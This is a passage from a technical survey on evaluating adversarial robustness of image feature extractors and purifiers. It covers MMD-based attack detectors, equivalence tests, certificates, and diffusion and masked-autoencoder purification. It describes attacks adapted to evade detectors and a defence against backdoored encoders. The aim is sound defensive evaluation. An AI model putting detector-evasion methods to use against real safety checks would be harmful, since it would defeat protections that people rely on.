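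The two teams ran the test on perturbations of very different sizes. FGSM with a budget of 0.275 can move an MNIST image a Euclidean distance of 7.7. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average distance of only 0.17. Attacks may also be unusually easy to detect on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner found that another detector worked on MNIST because the border pixels of clean digits are almost always exactly zero, while attacks make them slightly positive. That detector failed on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. An MMD test on pixels could benefit from the same difference in border pixels.

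Gao and colleagues reran the plain MMD test on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, and it failed again. They blamed the Gaussian kernel on pixels because it gives no extra weight to the places where clean and attacked images differ, and because nobody had tuned its bandwidth. They also blamed the dependence between attacked images, but dependence causes false alarms, so it can't explain why the test missed real attacks.

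Their own test compares images mainly by their features in the attacked classifier, using the tuned kernel described in the previous section. With 500 images per set and a budget of 8/255, it detected the six attacks more reliably than any existing test they compared it with. One of the six was Carlini and Wagner's attack, but at this budget it may have changed the images more than in the original experiment. The results therefore show that the plain test was weak, but not that the new one would have detected the attack in that experiment.

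The latest reply is from June 2026. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, tested Gao and colleagues' method on much smaller sets of images. They argue that MMD mostly picks up shifts in the average latent, while attacks also change how widely the latents spread. (With a characteristic kernel, MMD does respond to a change in spread, so this can only be a weakness in small samples.) They propose two other measures:

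- The variance measure compares how spread out the clean and attacked features are. The spread is the average similarity of a feature vector to itself minus the average similarity between different images.
- The perturbation measure adds random noise to each image many times, records how the features vary together, and compares these records between the two sets.

A combined test uses both. The table gives the share of trials in which each test detected attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, when every image in the tested set was adversarial.

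| Test | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | PGD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 65.0% | 83.2% |
| Variance measure | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Variance measure | PGD adapted to evade it | 18.6% | 32.6% | 41.6% | 61.4% |
| Combined test | PGD adapted to evade it | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

Using a single kernel was part of the problem. An MMD test that combines several kernels detected the ordinary PGD attack in 75.2% of trials with 10 images and in every trial with 30.

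### Why finding no difference proves little

With 10 images, Gao and colleagues' test found no significant difference in about 71% of trials, even though every tested image was adversarial and the network had no defence. A defender who relied on a single run of the test would therefore usually have passed an extractor that provides no protection.

The probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size is its power. For independent images, Gao and colleagues derive an approximation for large samples:

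power ≈ Φ( √n · M/s − r/(√n · s) )

Here n is the number of images in each set, M is the true squared MMD, s describes how much its estimate varies, and r sets the threshold for declaring a difference. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Power increases with the sample size and with M/s, the ratio that their kernel tuning maximises. Fitting the formula to the table's detection rates for 10 and 50 images gives a prediction of 68% for 30 images, close to the measured 65%, and about 96% for 100. A tester can choose the sample size by fitting the formula to a small pilot study in the same way.

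High power makes a negative result more informative, but the test still starts from the assumption that the distributions are equal and is designed to find evidence against it. To support a claim of robustness, the tester should use an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the difference is too large and requires evidence that it is small. The tester chooses the largest acceptable difference, the tolerance, before collecting the data. The measurement supports the claim only if its upper confidence limit is below the tolerance.

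Suppose a tester trains a classifier to tell clean latents from attacked ones and will tolerate an accuracy of up to 52%. The table uses a one-sided 95% confidence limit to show how the two kinds of test can disagree.

| Test latents | Measured accuracy | Significant difference? | Upper limit | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0% | No | 61.6% | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | No | 52.6% | Not shown |
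| 10,000 | 50.5% | No | 51.3% | Yes |
| 100,000 | 50.5% | Yes | 50.8% | Yes |

With 50 latents, the classifier scores no better than guessing, but its true accuracy could easily be 60%. With 100,000 latents, the difference is real but too small to matter by the chosen standard.

This limit applies only to the classifier the tester trained, and a more flexible one might do better. Mean paired displacement is more useful here because it limits how much an attack can reduce accuracy. If every correctly classified clean latent is at least 1 unit from the nearest latent the classifier labels differently, the error rate can rise by at most the mean displacement. A defender willing to accept a 15-percentage-point drop in accuracy would set a tolerance of 0.15 for the mean displacement.

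If 1,000 images have a mean displacement of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the upper limit is

0.10 + 1.645 · 0.20/√1,000 = 0.110

and the measurement supports the claim for this attack. With only 20 images, the same mean and standard deviation give an upper limit of about 0.18, and it doesn't.

### A protocol for testing an extractor

The following steps combine these points with those from earlier sections.

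1. Fix the layer, budget, measure, sample size and tolerance in advance. The layer has to be the one whose output the purifier receives. Gao and colleagues compared five layers of one network and found much larger differences near the output than in the early layers, so a small difference in an early layer says little about later ones. If the purifier corrects latents, the tester should measure the difference both before and after the correction.

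2. Attack the whole chain, from the pixels to the final label, with exact gradients. CLIPure's first evaluation went wrong at this point. The attack also has to be strong. Carlini and Wagner retrained a published detector that caught 99% of simple attacks. Against their own attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images, even though the attack made no attempt to evade it. They recommend starting with an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, because a system that fails this test will fail harder ones. A claim of robustness requires an attacker who knows everything. If an attack fails, the tester should find out why. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade one detector left 60% of the images detectable, because part of the attack's loss was on a scale that gradient descent handled badly. They designed a different attack instead of crediting the detector.

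3. Separate the images as the previous section described, with different source images for a permutation test and both versions of an image in the same half of the split for a trained classifier. The images should also be new to the network, because Gao and colleagues found that attacked versions of its training images depend on each other more than clean images do. If Carlini and Wagner's 10,000 attacked images and their clean images came from the same originals, the pairing would have made a small difference even harder to detect.

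4. Run three controls with the same sample size. Two sets of clean images should produce a false alarm about 5% of the time. Gao and colleagues rejected two versions of the MMD test, built on features from other detectors, because they raised far more. Random noise with the same budget shows whether the measure responds to attacks in particular or to any change. On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues measured an MMD of 0.105 between ordinary training and test images and 0.603 for FGSM at 0.275, but blurring gave 1.021 and removing some of the pixels gave 2.159. Finally, an undefended extractor should show a clear difference. If it doesn't, the test is too weak, and a small value for the new extractor means nothing.

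5. Measure the difference overall, within each class and between pairs, and include the images on which the attack failed. A pooled test can miss an attack that affects only some images. When Zhou and colleagues mixed 10 attacked images with 40 clean ones, Gao and colleagues' test found a difference in 5.2% of trials, about the rate of false alarms. An attack that changed the labels of one image in five could cost 20 points of accuracy and escape this test. Separating the classes can help. On MNIST, it halved the number of images that Grosse and colleagues needed to detect the 20-pixel attack, from 100 to 50. Their table and text disagree on whether to group images by true class or by the class the model predicts, but the bounds on accuracy require the true class.

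6. Repeat the measurements with attacks aimed at the latents and at the measure itself. An attack on the latents maximises ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ and looks for the largest displacement within the budget. An attack on the measure maximises L(h(x + δ), y) minus a weight times the measured difference, so it looks for wrong labels that the measure misses.

7. Report robust accuracy on the same attacked images. If accuracy is low and the measured difference is small, the measure has missed what matters. If both are high, the latents may have moved without crossing a decision boundary.

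Step 6 can change the result substantially. With 10 images, the variance measure detected ordinary PGD in every trial, but an attack that also tried to keep the variance difference small reduced detection to 18.6% of trials. Evading detection may also make an attack less effective against the classifier. Gao and colleagues built an attack that lowers their test statistic while raising the classification loss, and only 61.34% of its images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack. Their test still detected these images, but the attack could target only a version of the test with fixed settings, because the full test tunes its kernel on part of the data it is checking. The tester should therefore report both the measured difference and how many images still fool the classifier.

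### Guarantees that cover every allowed change

A confidence limit accounts for chance in which images the tester drew, but not for changes the attack never tried. Even a long attack tests only a tiny fraction of the changes within the budget. However many images the tester uses, the largest displacement the attack finds is only a lower limit on the largest one possible, and an upper limit has to be derived mathematically.

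The simplest upper limit is the Lipschitz bound from the previous section. No latent can move further than L · ‖δ‖, where L is the extractor's Lipschitz constant, but a useful value of L is hard to find. A quick method is to multiply the constants of the layers. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the product is 1,024. For the largest CIFAR-10 change, of length 1.74, the bound would then be about 1,800, even if no latent actually moved by more than 1. Like paired displacement, the bound also depends on the scale of the latents, so it has to be compared with the distance between classes.

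### Limits from mutual information

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, use a measure that doesn't depend on scale. The mutual information I(X; Z) between an image X and its latent Z describes how much knowing one reveals about the other. It is zero if they are independent. Zhu and colleagues define the representation vulnerability of an extractor f as the largest loss of mutual information that an attacker can cause:

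V = max over X′ of [ I(X; f(X)) − I(X′; f(X′)) ]

where X′ is any distribution of images that the attacker can produce by changing each clean image within the budget. The information left after the worst attack is J = I(X; f(X)) − V. For K equally common classes, they prove that every classifier using these latents satisfies

robust accuracy ≤ (J + log 2) / log K

The theorem can show that an extractor is inadequate without testing every classifier. The most robust CIFAR-10 network examined had an estimated J of 1.08, which puts the ceiling on its accuracy under attack at (1.08 + 0.69)/2.30, or 77%, using natural logarithms. Adversarially trained networks in general had ceilings of about 75% and measured accuracies of about 50%. Ordinary networks had an estimated J near zero and almost no accuracy under attack, but the log 2 term alone still gave them a ceiling of about 30%. With two classes,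 that term alone raises the ceiling to 100%, so the theorem gives no useful limit.

A high ceiling doesn't prove robustness. The latents might keep plenty of information about the background of a picture but none about the object in it. Low vulnerability does limit the damage in one simple case that Zhu and colleagues analyse, where two equally common classes follow normal distributions and the latent is just +1 or −1. Let G be the increase in error under attack for the best classifier, and let H(t) = −t log t − (1 − t) log(1 − t). Then

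log 2 − H(½ − G/2) ≤ V ≤ log 2 − H(½ − G)

so a vulnerability of 0.02 means that the attack raises the error by between 10 and 20 percentage points. (The published theorem has the two limits the wrong way round. In that order they can both hold only if G is zero.)

The definition covers the worst case, but the published estimates do not. Zhu and colleagues alternate between training a neural network to estimate the mutual information and taking PGD steps that change the images to reduce that information. The estimate of J is too high if PGD misses the worst attack and too low if the network misses some of the information. The resulting ceiling is therefore an estimate and is not guaranteed to hold.

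### A certificate for each image

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, prove a lower limit on the similarity between the clean and attacked latents of a single image. They start with any extractor f that gives latents of length 1 and replace it with a smoothed version, f̂(x), which adds random normal noise to the image many times and averages the latents. The noise has standard deviation σ (sigma) in every colour value. The guarantee depends on how well the original extractor withstands this noise, which they summarise in a score between 0 and 1:

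S(x) = ½ · (1 + average of cos(f(x + noise), f(x)))

For every change δ with ‖δ‖/σ < Φ⁻¹(S(x)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ,

cos(f̂(x + δ), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ ) − 1

This works because the noisy copies of x and those of x + δ largely overlap when δ is small compared with the noise, so the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can differ only slightly between the two sets. This holds whatever the attacker knows about the extractor or the measure.

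Suppose σ is 0.5 and noise leaves an average cosine similarity of 0.9, so that S is 0.95. No change of length 0.25 can then reduce the similarity below 0.75. Xia and colleagues also compute the radius within which the similarity is certain to stay at or above 0.5:

R = σ · ( Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − Φ⁻¹(0.75) )

In the example, R is 0.49.

They tested three extractors, each trained on images and text. To raise the score without retraining the extractor, they placed a small denoising network in front of it and a second network behind it to correct the latents. They estimated the score for each image from 10,000 noisy copies. The table gives results for σ = 0.5 and requires a similarity of at least 0.5. The attack columns show results under a strong version of PGD designed to reduce the similarity, with full access to the system.

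| Extractor | Average R, no added networks | Average R, with them | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Passed under attack at 0.5 | Passed under attack at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 94.3% | 37.2% | 100% | 58.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 98.1% | 56.4% | 100% | 45.8% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 74.0% | 22.0% | 92.2% | 5.0% |

For CLIP at a length of 0.5, the attack failed on every image, but the certificate covers only 37.2% of them. The true share of images that no attack can break is between 37.2% and 100%.

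Certifying a sample of images gives only a statistical estimate of how many new images could be certified. Xia and colleagues used 2,500 test pictures from 50 ImageNet classes, and 94.3% were certified against every change of length up to 0.25. Allowing for sampling error, the lower 95% confidence limit on that share for other pictures from the same classes is about 93.5%.

These lengths are small compared with most attacks. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 12, more than 20 times the average certified radius. The certificate also compares the smoothed latent of the attacked picture with the original latent of the clean one, but a purifier behind the smoothed extractor would receive smoothed latents in both cases. In the worked example, the two smoothed latents are guaranteed to be within about 26 and 42 degrees of the original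 latent, so they could be up to 68 degrees apart, a similarity of about 0.38.

A similarity of 0.5 doesn't guarantee the right label either. Xia and colleagues derive how similar the attacked latent has to be to the clean one before the closest text is certain to stay the same. Let a be the clean latent's similarity to the correct text, b its similarity to a competing text, and c the similarity between the two texts. The correct text stays ahead of the competitor if the similarity between clean and attacked latents is above

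√( 1 − (a − b)² / (2(1 − c)) )

If a is 0.30, b is 0.25 and c is 0.8, the required similarity is 0.997. Even if an extractor has a certified similarity of 0.9 for every picture, an attacker could still change labels with margins this narrow.

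## Do smaller latent differences go with higher accuracy under attack?

Certificates cover only small changes, so at ordinary attack budgets a defender has to rely on experiments that measure both the latent gap and robust accuracy. CRoPD and CMAP, discussed in earlier sections, each supply part of this evidence. CRoPD's accuracy under attack rose when training gave more weight to matching latents, but its tables don't report how far the latents moved. CMAP's MMD histograms show a clear difference between clean and attacked images but include no purified ones.

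Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured several kinds of difference alongside robust accuracy. They put three diffusion purifiers in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and attacked the first 1,000 test pictures with 40-step PGD, using exact gradients and a budget of 8/255. DDPM adds random noise in small steps and then removes it, drawing fresh noise at each removal step. The reverse-only version runs just the removal steps. DDIM adds noise and then removes it without drawing any more. On ImageNet, exact gradients took too much computation, so they attacked 200 pictures using BPDA and a budget of 4/255.

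### Purified pictures end up farther from the originals

The attack moved the CIFAR-10 pictures an average Euclidean distance of about 1.1 from their clean versions. After 100 steps of purification, this distance had grown to 3.6 with DDPM, 3.1 with the reverse-only version and 2.8 with DDIM. Structural similarity to the clean picture fell from about 0.96 to between 0.80 and 0.87. On ImageNet, the distance grew from 3.5 to 17.7. These purifiers therefore don't work by moving each picture back towards its original.

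Random noise of the same size as the attack gave almost the same result, with purification increasing the distance from 1.0 to 3.6. Of the noise levels tested, the smallest at which purification brought pictures closer to their originals was about four times as large. At that level, the distance fell only from 4.0 to 3.8. (The paper's table labels this noise 16/255, but the distances fit 32/255.) With noise about 16 times as large, it fell from 16.1 to 9.3. A diffusion purifier also changes clean pictures, and for small attacks this change is larger than the attack.

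### Fréchet distance and CLIP distance

Yuezhang and Wei also computed the Fréchet distance between purified attacked images and clean ones, using 768 features from the Inception network. Purification lowered this distance, as Nie and colleagues' theorem about noise would suggest. To compare the images semantically, Yuezhang and Wei measured the cosine distance between the CLIP latents of each attacked image and its clean original, before and after purification.

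The table combines these results for nine of the 15 settings tested. A positive CLIP figure means purification moved the latent closer to the original's. The compression rate is explained below. Robust accuracy is measured against an attacker who knows the purifier's random numbers.

| Purifier | Steps | Fréchet distance | Reduction in CLIP distance | Compression rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
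| DDPM | 20 | 0.198 | 0.025 | 0.420 | 1.0% |
| DDPM | 50 | 0.154 | 0.008 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| DDPM | 150 | 0.139 | −0.033 | 0.201 | 35.3% |
| Reverse-only | 20 | 0.150 | 0.036 | 0.355 | 3.5% |
| Reverse-only | 50 | 0.161 | 0.010 | 0.248 | 18.5% |
| Reverse-only | 150 | 0.201 | −0.027 | 0.177 | 43.0% |
| DDIM | 20 | 0.225 | 0.033 | 0.499 | 0.4% |
| DDIM | 50 | 0.179 | 0.020 | 0.364 | 2.2% |
| DDIM | 150 | 0.148 | −0.013 | 0.241 | 15.6% |

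A smaller Fréchet distance tends to go with higher robust accuracy. Over all 15 settings, the rank correlation between them is −0.62, where −1 would mean that they order the settings in exactly opposite ways. But for the reverse-only purifier, both rise as the number of steps increases from 20 to 150, the Fréchet distance by a third and robust accuracy from 3.5% to 43.0%.

With CLIP, the settings that moved latents back towards the originals were mostly the least robust. The rank correlation between the reduction in distance and robust accuracy is −0.87. A likely reason is that extra steps remove more of the attack but also change more of the picture.

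These results count against some forms of the matching argument more than others. The Fréchet distance tests only an overall match, using means and covariances, so it would miss a swap between cats and trucks. The CLIP distance tests a pairwise match, but only in direction. Both use features from a network other than the classifier under attack, and neither separates the classes, so the results don't contradict the class-by-class bound. All 15 settings also share one classifier. A researcher could test the argument directly by attacking several extractors and comparing each one's robust accuracy with the class-by-class gap in its own latents.

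Another problem is that both measures compare purified attacked pictures with unpurified clean ones. Suppose a purifier removes every attack completely but also brightens each picture slightly. Its outputs for a clean picture and the attacked version are identical, so the attack has no effect on accuracy, yet both measures could show a large difference. The loss of accuracy depends on the difference between purified attacked pictures and purified clean ones.

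### Compression predicts robust accuracy

Yuezhang and Wei's own explanation uses a measure of this kind, the compression rate. They add random noise n to a clean picture, within the same limit as the attack, and purify the picture with and without it, using the same random numbers both times:

compression rate = average of ‖g(x + n) − g(x)‖ / ‖n‖

The rate is the pairwise displacement that remains after purification, as a share of the displacement before it. A rate of 1 means that the noise comes through at full size, and 0 means that it disappears. Over the 15 settings, the rank correlation between this rate and robust accuracy is −0.99, so in pixel space a closer pairwise match after purification does go with higher accuracy under attack.

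A low rate isn't enough by itself, because a purifier that always returned the same picture would have a rate of 0 and be useless. Yuezhang and Wei therefore also require high accuracy on purified clean pictures. Their three purifiers reached between 85.5% and 87.5% at 100 steps.

Robust accuracy can also be predicted without attacking the purifier. DDPM at 100 steps has a rate of 0.231, so an attack of 8/255 reaches the classifier as a change of roughly 1.8/255. The next step is to search, for each purified clean picture, for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The predicted robust accuracy is the share of pictures for which that change is larger than the one that reaches the classifier. The prediction was 26.0% for DDPM (measured 23.7%), 10.6% for DDIM (measured 10.9%) and 40.9% for the reverse-only purifier (measured 34.9%).

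Such predictions can be too high because random noise mostly points in directions that the purifier shrinks strongly, while an attacker can look for others. A simple model shows why. Suppose clean pictures follow a normal distribution, and each purification step moves a picture a little way, h, along the gradient of the log-density. In a direction where clean pictures have variance σ², the step multiplies any change by

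1 − h/σ²

Changes along directions in which clean pictures vary little therefore shrink fastest. In an example with 3,072 directions, 40 have variance 1, the rest have variance 0.01, and h = 0.001. After 100 steps, a change along one of the 40 directions keeps 90% of its length, while a change along any other almost vanishes. The compression rate for random noise would be about 0.10, but an attack confined to the 40 directions would remain nearly intact. Clean pictures also differ from each other along these 40 directions, so a purifier that shrank changes along them would lose content.

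The ImageNet evidence is weaker. The method predicts 42.2% robust accuracy for DDPM at 4/255, which Yuezhang and Wei leave for others to test. Their own BPDA attack with known random numbers had already reduced a similar purifier's accuracy to 29.5%. The settings may differ, since the two purifiers' clean accuracies were 73.6% and 68.5%. But attacks with exact gradients are usually stronger than BPDA, so the prediction is probably too high.

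### Randomness raises accuracy without closing the gap

The robust accuracies in the table are far below those usually reported for diffusion purifiers because the attacker knows the random numbers. The next table shows results for an attacker who doesn't. The CIFAR-10 column is for DDPM at 100 steps under PGD, and the ImageNet column is for a similar purifier at 150 steps under BPDA.

| What the attacker does | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
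|---|---|---|
| Uses a single random draw at each step | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Averages over 15 draws (EOT) | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Uses the purifier's actual random numbers | 23.7% | 29.5% |

The purifier's random draws cause about 170 times as much variance in its output as small changes to the input do, so an attack computed for one set of draws is a poor approximation of the attack for another. On CIFAR-10, attacks computed for two different sets had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08. When the attack was averaged over draws, its similarity to the best attack for the actual draws rose to 0.17.

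Yuezhang and Wei explain the effect geometrically. They assume that, for a given picture and set of random numbers, the classifier is vulnerable mainly in one direction. A change fools the classifier if its component in that direction exceeds a threshold, so the successful changes of a given length form a cap around that direction. They tested this on the classifier alone by gradually turning random changes towards the adversarial direction. If the cap has a sharp edge, accuracy should drop suddenly as the change crosses it. On average, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the turn.

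In this model, an attack computed for the wrong random numbers fails because it points outside the cap. The measurements agree with this, since attacks more similar to the best one removed more of the extra accuracy. However, no attack had a similarity between about 0.2 and 1, so the relationship in that range is unknown.

An attacker usually can't learn the random numbers in advance, so 23.7% is too low for a purifier in use. The 59.3% is probably too high, because averaging over more draws should give a better attack. The choice between these figures matters for a study of latent gaps because randomness can add 36 percentage points to robust accuracy even though each fixed version of the purifier lets through just as much of the attack.

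### Which layers does purification restore?

A purified picture can match the clean one well in some layers of a network and badly in others. *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of purification layer by layer. Super-resolution enlarges the picture with a network that fills in detail, and the purifier then shrinks it back to its original size. Diffusion adds and removes noise, as before. Their PuriFlow method applies super-resolution first and diffusion second.

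They attacked a ResNet-50 classifier with PGD, then measured the distance between the features of each purified picture and its clean original at eight layers of another network, VGG-19. Super-resolution reduced the distance at every layer and restored early-layer features better than diffusion did, even when diffusion used more noise. Combining the two brought the features closer to the clean ones than diffusion alone did throughout the network.

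The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet under a PGD attack of 4/255 that targets only the classifier.

| Purification | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13% | 0.00% |
| Super-resolution | 73.68% | 30.70% |
| Diffusion | 74.52% | 38.37% |
| Super-resolution, then diffusion | 74.00% | 49.92% |

Diffusion and super-resolution together give both the closest features and the highest robust accuracy, which fits the matching argument. But diffusion alone is more robust than super-resolution alone, even though it restores the early layers less well, so a close match in those layers doesn't determine accuracy. The comparison is also inexact because the published feature distances come from an attack of 8/255.

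The choice of VGG-19 favours super-resolution because several super-resolution networks learn partly by matching VGG features. These include ESRGAN, which Park and colleagues use for most tests. Their results suggest that this training isn't essential to the gain in accuracy. With more diffusion noise, ESRGAN gave 68.75% robust accuracy, while MDSR, which they don't list among the networks trained this way, gave 69.47%. Replacing the super-resolution network with a wavelet filter, a simple denoising method, gave 68.63%, although clean accuracy was about two points lower.

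Applying super-resolution repeatedly gave results much like those for diffusion. Over three rounds, the attacked images moved farther from their originals in pixel space, but robust accuracy rose before levelling off, while clean accuracy fell.

PuriFlow also helped against attacks that account for the purifier. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, it raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 40.93% with diffusion alone to 52.92%. Under DiffAttack, which targets diffusion purifiers, robust accuracy rose from 28.13% to 43.75%. On CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT, adding super-resolution to a faster denoiser raised it only from 59.37% to 60.76%. The layer-by-layer distances were measured under attacks on the classifier alone, so they can't explain why the gain varies so much.

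Park and colleagues also argue geometrically that an ideal super-resolution network would move an attacked image close to the surface where clean images lie. The diffusion model would then be working on the kind of image it was trained on. But any part of the attack that runs along the surface would remain, and according to Yuezhang and Wei's analysis, diffusion preserves that part too.

### Relations between parts of a picture

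Dou and colleagues argue that purifiers which match features don't account for how the parts of a single picture relate. Their purifier, AMRM-Pure, builds on networks that rebuild hidden square patches of a picture from the rest. The simplest of these networks is a masked autoencoder (MAE). Its attention matrix A records how much each patch draws on every other patch.

In one example, the network rebuilds a hole in a roll of tape. With the clean picture, it mostly uses a similar hole and the area around it, but after an attack it uses distant patches that look quite different. Dou and colleagues measure this shift by how much A changes. On 150 pictures from each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, AutoAttack changed A sharply even at a budget of 0.01, and the error in rebuilding the hidden patches rose with it.

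The purifier doesn't have the clean picture's attention matrix at test time. It therefore changes the pixels of the attacked picture to reduce the reconstruction error, relying on this inequality:

attacked error ≥ ½ · clean error + ½ · average of [ C · ‖A_adv − A‖² − c ]

The average is over images and decoder layers, and C and c are constants. A lower bound is useful here, unlike in CLIPure, because a low reconstruction error limits how much the attention can have changed. The bound doesn't prove the method section's claim that reducing the error and restoring the attention are equivalent, because the constants allow one to improve without the other.

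The criticism of feature matching applies only to some comparisons. The network computes the attention matrix A from the patch latents, so A stays the same if every patch has the same latent as in the clean picture. Matching each patch latent to its clean counterpart therefore preserves the relations between patches. A comparison that pools patches or pictures could miss a change in these relations.

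In AMRM-Pure, Dou and colleagues fine-tuned an MAE purifier on the classification loss and attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images. Before purification, the attack changed the fine-tuned MAE's attention more than the original's. The change shrank substantially during purification, and the fine-tuned version had higher robust accuracy. A larger initial difference was compatible with better purification, as expected from the earlier argument about latent correction.

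The table shows robust accuracy under 200-step PGD with EOT at 8/255. MaskDiT combines masking with a diffusion model. DiffPure's CIFAR-10 result was obtained with a larger classifier than the others.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 42.20% | 11.57% | 39.70% |
| AMRM-Pure with MAE | 40.53% | 14.28% | 27.59% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 45.15% | 19.53% | 39.15% |
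| AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT | 50.57% | 24.39% | 46.57% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 62.13% | 29.91% | 55.90% |

The theory was developed for MAE, but the MAE version without fine-tuning is well behind DiffPure on SVHN and slightly behind on CIFAR-10. Most of the improvement comes with the diffusion model and the classification loss. The results support the system as a whole, but they don't show how much of its accuracy comes from restoring the relations between patches.

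### When a plausible latent has the wrong class

A latent can become more like clean ones without recovering the right class. Backdoored encoders show this clearly, although they are a different threat. They give a misleading latent to any picture containing the attacker's trigger. In the experiment from *The Platonic Defense* described earlier, adjusting such latents to suit a decoder trained on clean pictures stopped the attacker's label from appearing but almost never restored the true class.

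The paper's main method takes the missing information from other encoders. It passes the same picture through trusted encoders, such as DINOv2 and CLIP, and collects their latents r. A denoising network D then learns from clean pictures to recover the latent z of the encoder under inspection, by minimising a weighted average of

‖D(z + σn, r, σ) − z‖²

where n is random noise and σ sets its size. At test time, D moves a suspicious latent towards values that fit r. If the trigger affects only the tampered encoder, r still contains evidence of the true class, which the tampered latent may have lost.

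The method can also detect tampering. It learns an "energy" that is low when z and r fit together, ideally −log p(z | r) plus a term that depends only on r. For matched latents from the same clean picture, the average of −log p(z | r) is the uncertainty about z that remains once r is known. For mismatched latents from different pictures, it is higher by

I(Z; R) + average over r of KL( p(z) ‖ p(z | r) )

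where I(Z; R) is the mutual information between the two sets of latents. The divergence is never negative, so the difference in energy is at least I(Z; R). The more the encoders agree about clean pictures, the easier it is to spot a latent that doesn't belong. This check compares latents pair by pair but doesn't need the clean version of the picture, which a defender never has in practice.

However, the guarantee assumes that latents from different pictures are paired at random, so it doesn't cover an attacker who tries to make them fit. A backdoor affects only the tampered encoder, but an adversarial change to the pixels reaches every encoder. An attacker who knows the trusted encoders can therefore try to move all the latents towards the same wrong class.
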